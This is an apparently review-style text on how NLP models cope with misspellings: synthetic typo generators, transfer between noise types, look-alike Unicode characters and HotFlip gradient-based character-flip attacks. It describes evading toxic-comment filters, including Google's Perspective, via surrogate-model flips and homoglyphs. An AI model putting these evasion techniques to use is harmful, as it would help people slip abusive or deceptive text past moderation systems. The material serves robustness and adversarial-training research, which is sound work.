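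Single swaps were the rarest of the four edits in all three languages. Yet Sperduti and Moreo tabulate 23 studies with synthetic misspellings, and 14 of them use swaps. Swaps are easy to program, but they may matter less in ordinary writing than their popularity in experiments suggests. However, the misspelling counts come from edited articles and learner essays, and fast typists may well make more swaps.

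Sperduti and Moreo report that a 2007 study of emails, text messages and call-centre logs found that writers consistently used the same abbreviations and that some kept making the same errors. A program that picks each error independently does not reproduce this consistency.

### Generators fitted to real errors

A lookup table can only repeat recorded errors, while a fitted generator estimates probabilities from those errors and uses them to misspell any word. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a very simple generator by measuring how often each of the four edits occurred in the natural errors and applying the edits to their training text in the same proportions.

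A confusion matrix also models which letters people or machines confuse. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, describe how to build one. A program aligns each noisy sentence with its corrected version using Levenshtein distance, then counts how often each character *a* appears as *b*:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{N(a\to b)}{\sum_{c} N(a\to c)}$$

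N(a→b) is the number of times that *a* in the clean text lines up with *b* in the noisy text, including cases where the character is unchanged. The empty symbol ε stands for a missing character, so P(ε|a) is the probability of deleting *a* and P(b|ε) is the probability of inserting *b*. To misspell *spell*, the program places an ε before, between and after the letters, then draws a replacement for each letter and each ε. Replacing the ε after *s* with *m* gives *smpell*, and replacing an *l* with ε gives *spel*.

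The matrix applies the same probabilities at every position, so most sentences end up with close to the average number of errors. By contrast, Namysl and colleagues found that optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of printed pages into text, left many sentences perfect and a few almost unreadable.

To imitate this pattern, they trained a neural network to "translate" clean text into noisy text, one character at a time. The network estimates the probability of each noisy character from the whole clean text and the noisy characters it has already produced:

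$$p(\tilde{x}\mid x)=\prod_{i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_{i-1},\,x)$$

Here x is the clean text and x̃ is the noisy version. The program draws each character at random from these probabilities, so the same sentence can get different errors each time.

Such a network needs far more examples than a confusion matrix does. Namysl and colleagues rendered 10 million clean sentences as images, using 90 fonts and random distortions, and ran OCR software on them. This produced pairs of clean and misread sentences without human annotation. But the errors are OCR errors, such as *1s* for *is* and *mice* for *nice*, and there is no equivalent tool for producing typing errors on demand.

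They also tested whether training on scanning errors helps a model handle human misspellings. The task was to find names of people, places and organizations in news text, and the score was F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of predicted names that were right. A model trained on clean text scored 88.79. Training with the confusion matrix raised this to 90.82, and the better of two versions of the neural generator raised it to 90.92. The two methods differ by less than the variation between training runs. On a second dataset, for part-of-speech tagging, the confusion matrix did better.

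Namysl and colleagues suggest that how they made the test set may explain this. They injected misspellings from lookup tables at a fixed rate, so the test set lacked the uneven distribution that their generator imitates. One table was Belinkov and Bisk's, and the other held the pairs generated from Facebook's query log. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how either generator would do on naturally misspelled sentences.

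KaziText, the generator in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, bases its errors on ones people make. It can apply several common error types to the same text, such as inserting, removing or replacing punctuation. It estimates how often each type occurs, and the probabilities within each type, from grammatical error correction corpora. Its designers avoided hand-written rules for specific languages. They also wanted to learn the error types from data, but the corpora were too small. KaziText can cover more than spelling, but any bias in who wrote the corpora carries over into its probabilities.

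### Generators based on the keyboard

Zhao and colleagues' generator, MulTypo, requires no corpus of errors for each language. It combines the language's keyboard layout with general findings about typing. The user chooses what share of the words should receive typos, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so it picks a nine-letter word 1.5 times as often as a four-letter word. It skips numbers.
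2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter is never eligible, and the weight rises steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.
3. It picks an edit. Insertions have a probability of 15.25 per cent and the other three edits 28.25 per cent each, because a study of keystroke logs found insertions to be less common.

Substitutions and insertions use only the keys immediately left and right of the intended one. Swaps occur only between letters that a trained typist would type with different hands, since such errors often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

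Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's typos looked human by asking at least 15 people per language to judge 30 misspelled sentences each. MulTypo had altered half of the sentences, and a program that made the same four kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard had altered the rest. In English, the judges considered an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's. MulTypo did significantly better in all twelve languages except Arabic. The judges did not assess whether the typos occurred in realistic proportions. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the judges were neither native nor near-native speakers.

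MulTypo models physical keyboards only. Touchscreens produce different errors, and autocorrect changes some of them before anyone sees the text.

### One word, three models

The German word *trotzdem* ("nevertheless") shows how much the choice of generator matters. A uniform random model picks one of the four edits, a position and, if needed, a new letter, each with equal probability. A keyboard model such as MulTypo favours neighbouring keys. A phonetic model converts the word to sounds and spells them differently. The table gives the approximate probability of three misspellings when each model makes one error in the word, assuming a 30-letter German alphabet.

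| Misspelling | Uniform random | Keyboard (MulTypo) | Phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *trozdem* | 3.1% | 3.6% | likely |
| *trottdem* | 0.1% | 2.0% | never |
| *trotkdem* | 0.1% | never | never |

*Trottdem*, a misspelling of *trotzdem*, is a slip of the finger, because T is next to Z on a German keyboard. MulTypo is almost 20 times as likely as the uniform model to produce it. *Trotkdem* has no obvious cause, but the uniform model produces it as often as *trottdem*. *Trozdem* is a real error from Belinkov and Bisk's sample, and it sounds the same as the correct word. MulTypo and the uniform model produce it only when they happen to delete the second *t*, and they are about equally likely to do so. Modeling the keyboard layout therefore does little to reproduce the phonetic errors that made up about a third of that sample.

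Belinkov and Bisk concluded that good synthetic errors will probably require more knowledge of phonetics and grammar. Sperduti and Moreo list seven kinds of synthetic misspelling, none of which is phonetic. One likely reason is that a phonetic model needs the pronunciation rules of each language, while a keyboard model needs only a keyboard layout.

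## Does robustness to one kind of noise carry over to others?

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise barely helped with natural misspellings. Two years later, Karpukhin and colleagues used the same translation task and misspellings from the same kinds of sources, and found that it helped a lot. The disagreement matters because a program can generate synthetic noise for any language, while corpora of real errors are scarce. Spelling mistakes also vary between groups of people and over time, so even a corpus of real errors may not match the errors a system later receives.

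### A milder mixture of noise

Karpukhin and colleagues trained transformers with a character CNN to translate German, French and Czech into English. Each word of the training text had a 60 per cent chance of staying unchanged and a 10 per cent chance each of a single deletion, insertion, substitution or swap at a random position. They never edited one-letter words, and their swaps left the first and last letters in place.

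In the ten-word sentence *The old whale swam slowly past the small fishing boat*, the program misspells four words on average. One draw might produce *The old whle swam slwoly past the smalk fishing boaft*. The program draws new errors in every epoch (a full pass through the training data), so the next version might be *Th old whale swjm slowly past tqhe small fishing boat*. Over ten epochs, *whale* appears correctly about six times and with each kind of edit about once. Each word has a 60 per cent chance of being left alone, so all ten are correct in only 0.6 per cent of draws, but nearly every version has some correct words that the model can use to interpret the others. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise instead altered almost every word, in the same way in every epoch.

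For the test sets, Karpukhin and colleagues injected recorded human errors at three rates. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Language | Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained with noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
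| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

At the highest rate, noise training recovered half of the BLEU the German system lost to misspellings, 28 per cent of the French loss and 21 per cent of the Czech. The models never saw a human error in training, so they could not have memorized the test errors. But the large gains occurred only when a quarter or more of the words were wrong, which is rare outside experiments. With 2 or 3 per cent of words misspelled, the gain was about 1 point in French and close to zero in German and Czech.

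The scores are not directly comparable with Belinkov and Bisk's, because the two studies injected errors into different shares of the text. In Czech, for instance, Belinkov and Bisk changed 51 per cent of the test words. It is fairer to compare each study's gain over its own clean-trained model. In German, Belinkov and Bisk's best purely synthetic mixture gained 1.57 points on natural errors, compared with 10.85 here.

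### Which edits made the difference?

To find out which edits mattered, Karpukhin and colleagues retrained the German system with one kind of edit at a time, then with the full mixture minus one kind. They tested every version at the highest rate of natural errors.

| Edit | BLEU with this edit only | Change from no noise (12.49) | BLEU with the other three edits | Change from full mixture (23.34) |
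|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | +4.90 | 14.96 | −8.38 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | +2.51 | 18.81 | −4.53 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | −3.11 |
| Swap | 14.04 | +1.55 | 23.07 | −0.27 |

Deletion was the most useful edit by both measures, followed by insertion, and the French and Czech systems showed the same trend. Substitution had no effect by itself, but removing it from the mixture lowered performance by 3 points. Swaps helped a little by themselves but added almost nothing once the model had seen the other edits.

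The single-edit versions had misspellings in only 10 per cent of the training words, while the full mixture had them in 40 per cent. The mixture's advantage over deletion alone could therefore come from the variety of edits or from the amount of noise. A version with deletions in 40 per cent of the words would separate the two. The amount of noise cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the mixture without deletion scored 2.4 points lower than deletion alone, even though it presumably had misspellings in 30 per cent of the words rather than 10.

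Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion and insertion matter because they change the distances between letters. For example, a filter in the character CNN might respond to *tur* in *nature*. If a substitution produces *natxre*, the *t* and *r* are still two positions apart, as they are in *tur*. If a deletion produces *natre*, they are adjacent, so no three-letter window has both in the positions that match the filter. Training on deletions would then make the filters less sensitive to shifts in letter position. Belinkov and Bisk used only noise that preserves word length, so their models would not have learned this tolerance.

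A simpler explanation is that deletion training may help because omitted letters were common in Belinkov and Bisk's sample of German errors, and swaps may be redundant because they are rare in it. The ablation fits this explanation and greater tolerance in the filters equally well. Scoring the test errors by type would help distinguish the two. If deletion training also helped a lot with errors other than omissions, only greater tolerance in the filters would explain it.

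Experiments on other architectures give the first explanation little support. Bergmanis and colleagues trained one Latvian system on swapped letters and another on deleted letters, and the first did as well on deletions as the second. But the swap-trained system used subword units, had no character filters and was tested on mild noise, so the result does not rule out a special role for deletion in character CNNs.

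The two studies differ in more than their choice of edits. Belinkov and Bisk used an older recurrent network, left almost no clean words in their synthetic training sets and never redrew the noise. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, but the ablation suggests they matter less than the edits. With a transformer, mostly clean words and fresh noise in every epoch, training on substitutions alone still changed the German score by only −0.50 and training on swaps alone by 1.55. In Belinkov and Bisk's German experiments, the changes were −0.14 for keyboard substitutions and −0.65 for swaps. The newer set-up therefore did little for natural errors until the noise included deletions or insertions.

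### Slang and abbreviations

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their training method on MTNT, the collection of Reddit comments, without injecting any errors. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They call this finding preliminary because they did not try many kinds of noise, but they also give reasons to expect it. A spell checker finds relatively few errors in MTNT, and the comments differ from edited text mainly in their new words and names, borrowings from other languages, grammar and emoticons.

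Many of the unusual spellings are also too far from the standard form for the training program to produce, because it makes at most one edit per word. French speakers shorten *catholique* to *catho*, which takes five deletions. Allowing more random edits would be an inefficient solution, since deleting five of the ten letters at random could leave any of 252 strings, and writers use only one of them. A model can learn *catho* more easily as a word in its own right, from text in which people use it.

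Deliberate misspellings are also more regular than accidental ones. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes an experiment in which ordinary word vectors, trained on social media text, captured some deliberate variants without any special method. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models handle scrambled words, notes that these vectors did well on lengthened words such as *sooorry*. Sperduti and Moreo explain that writers lengthen words in predictable contexts to express emotion, while accidental errors can occur anywhere.

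Typos account for little of the difficulty of user text. In *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021) translated French comments from Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and a health forum, using models trained on film and television subtitles without added noise. They expected models that read single characters to cope well with irregular spelling, but the character-level system char2char scored lower than a transformer with BPE units. On the comments from Facebook, Twitter and the forum, char2char scored 23.8 BLEU and the transformer 27.5. On the Reddit comments (MTNT), the scores were 25.7 and 28.3. The systems also differ in architecture, so the text units may not account for the whole gap.

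Rosales Núñez and colleagues then labelled the unusual features of 400 sentences, the 100 best and 100 worst translations from each system. Names and irregular capital letters caused the most trouble. Char2char turned the game name *flappy bird* into *flappe bird*, and it produced only 8 hash signs for one test set where the reference translations had 345. It did somewhat better than the transformer on missing diacritics and repeated letters, which are closer to typos. The comments also contained abbreviations such as *pdt* for *pendant* ("during") and *mdp* for *mot de passe* ("password"), both more than one edit away from the full form.

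Rare characters caused errors elsewhere in the string too. When Rosales Núñez and colleagues trained char2char to copy random strings, it scored 92.9 BLEU on strings made of familiar characters and 54.5 on strings that included new ones. Replacing more of the rare characters with a single unknown symbol improved both copying and translation. In the translation model, reducing the character vocabulary from 300 to 70 raised the score on the Facebook, Twitter and forum comments from 23.8 to 24.6, without any noise training.

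### Look-alike characters

New characters can also easily hide a word from a filter. A person reads *pаypal* correctly even if the first *a* is a Cyrillic letter, but a model looks up a different vector for that letter. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested whether models could learn to handle such replacements. Their program, VIPER, replaces each character, with probability p, with one of up to 20 lookalikes. Human readers recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters on average, even when VIPER changed 80 per cent of them. Part-of-speech taggers fell below 60 per cent of their score on clean text when VIPER changed 40 per cent of the characters.

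Eger and colleagues defined similarity in two ways so that the training and test replacements would differ. For training, they drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and chose the characters whose images were closest to the original's. For testing, they chose characters whose official Unicode descriptions name the same letter, such as "Latin small letter a with grave". The two lists share only four or five of the 20 replacements for a typical letter, so the model had not seen most of the test replacements in training.

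Training used a noise rate of p = 0.2, and testing included higher rates. With half of the test characters replaced, this training raised the part-of-speech tagging score by about 12 percentage points, measured relative to the clean score. It added 17 points for chunking, which groups words into phrases. It did not help with converting written words to their pronunciation, a task that requires an output for each letter, so the model has no neighbouring words from which to guess a missing letter. Training helped with pronunciation only in an easier test, in which each letter had a single replacement that the model might already have seen.

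Eger and colleagues suspected that some of the benefit was general. A model that often sees damaged input may learn to depend less on any one character, much as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes it depend less on any one unit. They tested this by training models on random replacements that did not look like the original letters. These models also became more robust to look-alikes, but less so than models trained on visually similar characters, so only part of the benefit depended on the characters' appearance.

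Eger and colleagues raised the gain in part-of-speech tagging from 12 to about 20 points by combining noise training with character vectors built from pixel images of the characters. Without noise training, these vectors had slightly lowered the score. Even with both methods, chunking stayed below 60 per cent of its clean score when 90 per cent of characters were replaced.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

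Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, made a broader comparison with RoBERTa, a transformer encoder similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it separately on ten kinds of noise and tested each version on the others. Besides shuffled letters, keyboard typos and natural misspellings, the noises included look-alikes and four less common changes:

- **Inserted symbols** put punctuation marks or spaces inside a word, as in *h}ar}m}less*.
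- **Phonetic respelling** converts a word to its sounds and back to letters with two neural networks, as in *attaks*.
- **Joined words** lack the space between them, as in *attacksare*.
- **Shortened words** lack their vowels (*hrmlss*) or their last letter (*harmles*).

The table gives part-of-speech tagging accuracy when the program altered half the words in each test sentence. Rows show the training noise, and columns show the test noise.

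| Training noise | Inner letters shuffled | Inserted symbols | Keyboard | Natural | Phonetic | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 46.9 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 89.1 | 48.1 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 87.2 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 86.9 | 54.8 |
| Inserted symbols | 71.4 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 87.1 | 56.1 |
| Keyboard | 74.1 | 59.3 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 86.9 | 58.1 |
| Natural | 70.9 | 53.6 | 67.1 | 81.0 | 88.1 | 53.2 |
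| Phonetic | 70.6 | 44.4 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 94.4 | 49.3 |
| Look-alikes | 74.6 | 60.8 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 87.7 | 66.6 |

For each type of test noise, the model trained on that type scored highest. Training on keyboard typos raised accuracy on natural misspellings by only 2.6 points, compared with 15.6 for training on natural misspellings. As in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, though, a model trained on natural errors may have memorized some of the test errors. Training on keyboard typos helped more on a second task, natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It raised accuracy on natural misspellings in that task from 65.6 to 74.3 per cent.

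Eger and Benz sort the noises into three groups within which training tends to help: shuffled letters, phonetic respellings, and a large group that contains keyboard typos, natural errors, look-alikes, inserted symbols and shortened words. But the help is often one-sided:

- **Keyboard typos and inserted symbols.** Training on keyboard typos added 12.4 points on inserted symbols in tagging and 17.3 in inference. Training on inserted symbols added only 1.4 and 2.7 points on keyboard typos.
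- **Full and inner shuffling.** In tagging, training on fully shuffled words added 3.7 points on words with shuffled inner letters, while the reverse had no effect.
- **Keyboard typos and inner shuffling.** Training on keyboard typos added 3.5 points on shuffled inner letters, but training on shuffled inner letters cost 1.4 points on keyboard typos.

Inserted symbols leave all the original letters in the text. A model can learn to skip the symbols, which probably explains why training on them brought accuracy on this noise back to 88.4 per cent. Skipping symbols doesn't help when letters are wrong. Keyboard typos destroy letters, so a model trained on them has to identify words from the letters that remain, which also helps when symbols interrupt a word.

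The evidence on phonetic respelling is thin. In tagging, training on most kinds of noise slightly lowered accuracy on respelled text, by about as much as on clean text. But the test was easy, since even the model trained without noise lost less than 8 points. Eger and Benz explain that their program changed few words because it often converted a word back to its original spelling. Split words are also hard to assess, because the space was one of about thirty symbols that the program could insert, and there are no separate results for it.

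The inference task included a separate test of joined words. With the program's setting at 50 per cent, joined words lowered the accuracy of a model not trained on noise from 90.4 to 77.5 per cent. Training on keyboard typos raised accuracy on this test to 80.3 per cent, while training on inserted symbols lowered it to 76.4 and training on fully shuffled words lowered it to 68.9. Training on extra spaces did not help the model handle joined words.

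A defender usually does not know which noise will come next, so Eger and Benz also trained on all the noises except the one they tested on. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over all noises and noise levels, relative to the clean score.

| Training noise | Tagging | Inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test noise | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All except the test noise | 4 | 10 | 9 |
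| One other noise | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on the mixture worked better than training on a single unrelated noise in every task, but in tagging it achieved only a quarter of the gain from training on the test noise itself. For toxic comments, much of the apparent transfer is a general improvement in the classifier, because noise training also raised its score on clean comments from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

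### When does robustness transfer?

Part of this pattern follows from the objective of noise-augmented training. Let q be the training noise and r the test noise, and let C be the largest ratio between the probabilities they give to any misspelled version x′ of a text x. Since a loss is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim r}\big[\ell(x')\big]\;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\ell(x')\big],\qquad C=\max_{x'}\frac{r(x'\mid x)}{q(x'\mid x)}$$

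A very low loss under the training noise therefore guarantees a low loss under the test noise on the same texts, as long as C is not too large. Shuffling all five letters of *noise* gives 120 equally likely orders, while shuffling only the inner letters gives 6. For a model trained on full shuffling and tested on inner shuffling, C is 1/6 divided by 1/120, or 20. For a model trained on inner shuffling and tested on full shuffling, C is infinite because inner shuffling never produces orders such as *iones*, so there is no guarantee. This asymmetry appeared in both the translation and tagging experiments.

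The guarantee is weak for whole sentences because the ratios multiply. Two five-letter words already give C = 400. In practice, transfer also requires the model to learn something about misspelled words that it can reuse in new combinations.

Karpukhin and colleagues' noise can produce most misspellings that are one edit away from the correct word. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted such single edits among natural errors and found that their share was highest in German, followed by French and then Czech. The share of lost BLEU that noise training recovered follows the same order. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on how many of the test errors the training noise covers, but three languages are too few to establish a relationship, especially as they also differ in grammar and amount of training data. Sperduti and Moreo consider complete coverage nearly impossible because letters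 can combine in too many ways and people keep inventing new spellings.

Coverage cannot explain why training on random replacements helped with look-alikes, or why training on keyboard typos helped with inserted symbols. The model probably learned to rely more on the surrounding words and the intact letters. That strategy works for many kinds of damage, especially in tasks where context is informative, such as tagging, but it failed for pronunciation.

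Noise training can also harm a model by teaching it to ignore information it later needs. Shuffling makes letter order useless, and a model that learns to ignore it has trouble finding the boundary between two joined words. At the highest noise level in the inference task, training on fully shuffled words lowered accuracy on joined words from 69.1 to 50.9 per cent. Training on all nine other noises together, including both kinds of shuffling, lowered it to 62.8, while training on keyboard typos alone raised it to 73.4.

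## What is gained by choosing the character flips with gradients?

Noise-augmented training rarely includes the most harmful edit, and an exhaustive search for it at every training step would take far too long. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) made the search practical for character-level models by using the gradient to estimate the effect of every substitution at once.

### How the gradient scores a substitution

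A character-level model receives each letter as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that letter and a 0 in the entry for every other character in the alphabet. HotFlip represents a substitution, or flip, by a vector v that records how these entries change across the text. If *b* replaces the letter *a* at position i, v has −1 in that position's entry for *a*, +1 in its entry for *b* and 0 everywhere else.

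The gradient of the loss J measures, for every entry, how fast the loss would rise if that entry increased slightly. For a small change v to the input x, with correct answer y, the new loss is approximately

$$J(x+v,\,y)\;\approx\;J(x,y)+\nabla_x J(x,y)^{\top} v$$

Because v has only two entries that are not zero, the last term reduces to a difference:

$$J(x+v,\,y)-J(x,y)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

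Here x_i^(b) is the entry for *b* at position i. HotFlip therefore estimates the change in loss as the gradient at the new letter minus the gradient at the old one, and picks the position and letter with the largest difference.

The gradient has a value even for letters that are not in the text, because the network multiplies each one-hot vector by a table of letter vectors. If e_a and e_b are the vectors for *a* and *b*, and h is the gradient with respect to the letter vector at position i, then flipping *a* to *b* there changes the loss by an estimated (e_b − e_a)·h. This measures how far the flip moves the letter vector in the direction that raises the loss.

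Suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review containing the word *bad* as negative, and the alphabet has only four letters. The gradient values in this table are invented.

| Position | *a* | *b* | *d* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter (*b*) | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second letter (*a*) | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third letter (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Changing the first letter to *d* has the highest score, 0.9 − (−0.4) = 1.3. But the result is *dad*, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did not allow flips that produce another word in the vocabulary, since these are more likely to change the meaning. Changing the second letter to *k* has the next highest score, 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1, so HotFlip produces *bkd*. If the loss was 0.3, the estimated new loss is 1.4, so the estimated probability of the correct class falls from 74 to about 25 per cent.

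A sentence of 106 characters, the average in SST-2, allows 2,756 single-character substitutions with an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. Measuring their effects exactly would take 2,756 runs of the model. HotFlip runs the model forward once to compute the loss and backward once to compute the gradient, then estimates the effect of each substitution by subtracting one gradient entry from another.

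Gradients only approximate how a flip changes the loss. The approximation holds for small changes, but a flip replaces one letter's vector with a quite different one, and the loss can curve between the two. HotFlip's estimates are therefore more useful for ranking flips than for predicting the new loss.

### Insertions, deletions and longer attacks

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a chain of flips. The model gives each word a fixed number of character slots and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol. Inserting *r* into *bad* to get *brad* changes *a* to *r* in the second slot, *d* to *a* in the third and padding to *d* in the fourth. Deleting the *a* from *bad* changes the second slot to *d* and the third to padding. HotFlip adds up the gradient differences for the N flips in the chain and divides the sum by √(2N), the length of the vector that combines the flips, which has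 N entries of −1 and N of +1. Without the division, edits near the start of a long word would tend to get larger scores because they shift more letters.

To make several edits, HotFlip applies the best one, recomputes the gradient on the edited text and continues. A greedy search follows a single sequence of edits, while a beam search keeps the b most promising sequences at each step. With beam search, an attack with r edits takes about b × r forward and backward passes. Measuring the loss of every flip exactly would multiply this by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

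*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai et al., 2019) measured how much the gradient and the beam each contribute by attacking a classifier of toxic comments and counting the flips needed to change its prediction. Random flips took 56.0 on average, HotFlip took 13.8 with a greedy search, and a beam of ten lowered this to 4.5. About 15 per cent of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, which require many flips. On the rest, the averages were 24.6 for random flips, 2.24 for the greedy search and 2.16 for the beam, so nearly all of the advantage on those comments came from the gradient.

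Because the gradient's estimates can be wrong, Gil and colleagues also tried a version that uses them only to narrow down the candidate flips, then runs the model on many of those. It needed 3.2 flips instead of 4.5 but took almost three times as long.

A second network was trained to imitate HotFlip's choices, and its flips were tested on Google's Perspective service, whose parameters are not public. The flips removed the label "toxic" from 42 per cent of 136 toxic comments. Keeping a model's gradients secret is therefore only a partial defence, since an attacker can use the gradients of a similar model.

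### Training on gradient-chosen flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG-News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four topics. Their classifier used a character CNN followed by a recurrent network. In one article, changing *mood* to *mooP* switched the prediction from World, with 57 per cent confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95 per cent. Using a beam search of width ten and changing at most 10 per cent of the characters, the attack could make the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 per cent confidence for more than 90 per cent of the articles. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49 per cent on clean articles to 85.71 per cent on attacked ones.

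Changing a single letter may matter so much because the character CNN can give a misspelling a vector close to those of unrelated words. After a flip from *local* to *loral*, the nearest words were *moral*, *coral* and variants of them, and *local* was not among the five nearest.

For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the attack. They used only character substitutions, or flips, because insertions and deletions take much longer to generate. For each training text, the program ran one forward and one backward pass, ranked the flips and applied the best ones together, changing 20 per cent of the characters. It then added the edited texts to the training batch. The program kept generating new examples as the parameters changed, so the flips always targeted the current model.

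They compared this with two alternatives. One added random character flips. The other was an existing method for word vectors, which they adapted to characters. It shifted the letter vectors in a harmful direction without producing real text. The test attack was HotFlip with a beam search, again using only substitutions.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
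| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on letter vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Gradient-chosen flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Random flips barely helped, while gradient-chosen flips lowered the attack's success rate by almost 29 points. Adding noise to the letter vectors was less effective, perhaps because the shifted vectors usually don't match any actual character, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker can type.

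But the classifier is still easy to fool, since 69 per cent of attacks succeed. If that rate counts only articles that the model first classified correctly, training on gradient-chosen flips raised worst-case accuracy from about 2 per cent to 28 per cent, compared with 4 per cent after training on random flips.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the difference between the training attack and the stronger test attack. During training, the program scores every flip on the unedited text and applies them all at once. The first flip changes the gradient, so the other scores are out of date. For example, two flips may disrupt the same filter when one would have been enough. The test attack recomputes the gradient after each flip and compares ten sequences of flips. For an article of 200 characters, its limit of 20 flips allows about 200 forward and backward passes,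 compared with one of each in training.

Using the full beam search in training would remove this difference but make each step far slower. Image recognition has the same trade-off: the strongest attacks are too slow to use in training, and they can still break models trained on weaker attacks.

### One edit per word in translation

A year later, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to the translation task that Belinkov and Bisk had used, with a similar character CNN. They added swaps to the possible edits and sped up the training attack further. They picked the best edit for each word separately and applied these edits in parallel, rather than ranking all edits across the text. Training took three times as long as on clean text alone.

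They also checked the gradient's estimates against the true change in loss. For each sentence in the German test set, they flipped one letter in every word, using the flip with the highest estimate. The rank correlation between the estimated and true increases was 0.61, where 1 means that both rank the sentences identically. The estimates also varied less than the true increases. This is moderate but indirect support for the method, because an attacker needs to rank different flips within one sentence, while they ranked different sentences, each with many flips at once.

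The advantage of gradients depends on how many edits the attacker may make. With one edit in every word, random swaps already did severe damage, lowering the German system to 4.74 BLEU, slightly below the 4.94 under gradient-chosen swaps. Gradients mattered more when the attacker had a precise goal, such as removing a specific word from the translation. In French, successful attacks of this kind took 1.9 character edits on average with gradients and 7.7 without. A targeted attack can also choose the replacement word. Ebrahimi and colleagues turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in a translation from German by misspelling *Psychotherapeut*.

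They compared training on random edits with training on gradient-chosen ones, using insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps in the proportions found in natural errors. They also trained an "ensemble", a single model trained on both clean and misspelled text. Half of the misspelled examples had gradient-chosen edits, and the other half had either natural errors or fully shuffled words. The table gives the French BLEU scores, with Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of shuffled words, keyboard typos and natural errors for comparison.

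| Training text | Clean | Natural | Keyboard | Shuffled | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

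The model trained on gradient-chosen edits translated randomly edited text as well as the model trained on random edits did, which fits the relation between the two training objectives. But the randomly trained model scored only 13.60 on gradient-chosen edits. That figure exaggerates the gap because Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked each noise-trained model on test text that already contained its own kind of noise, so the randomly trained model's text was damaged twice and the gradient-trained model's only once.

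On natural errors in French, gradient-based training scored 23.65 and random training 21.59. Gradient-based training also did better in German and Czech, by about 1.5 points. But its lead was even larger on clean text: 2.7 points in French, 3.5 in German and 3.2 in Czech. The higher scores on natural errors may therefore reflect better translation in general rather than more tolerance of misspellings. The training mix may be one cause, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they had to include clean text alongside the gradient-chosen edits to keep the clean score high, whereas they based the random training on Belinkov and Bisk's procedure, which replaces the clean text. An experiment that held the share of clean text constant would show how much the gradients themselves contribute on natural errors.

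Gradients helped little with shuffled words. In French, the gradient-trained model scored 7.78 on them, only 3 points more than the model trained on clean text. It was trained with one edit per word, and shuffling a long word usually takes many. Gradients only select the most harmful of the edits allowed in training, so they cannot prepare the model for other edits.

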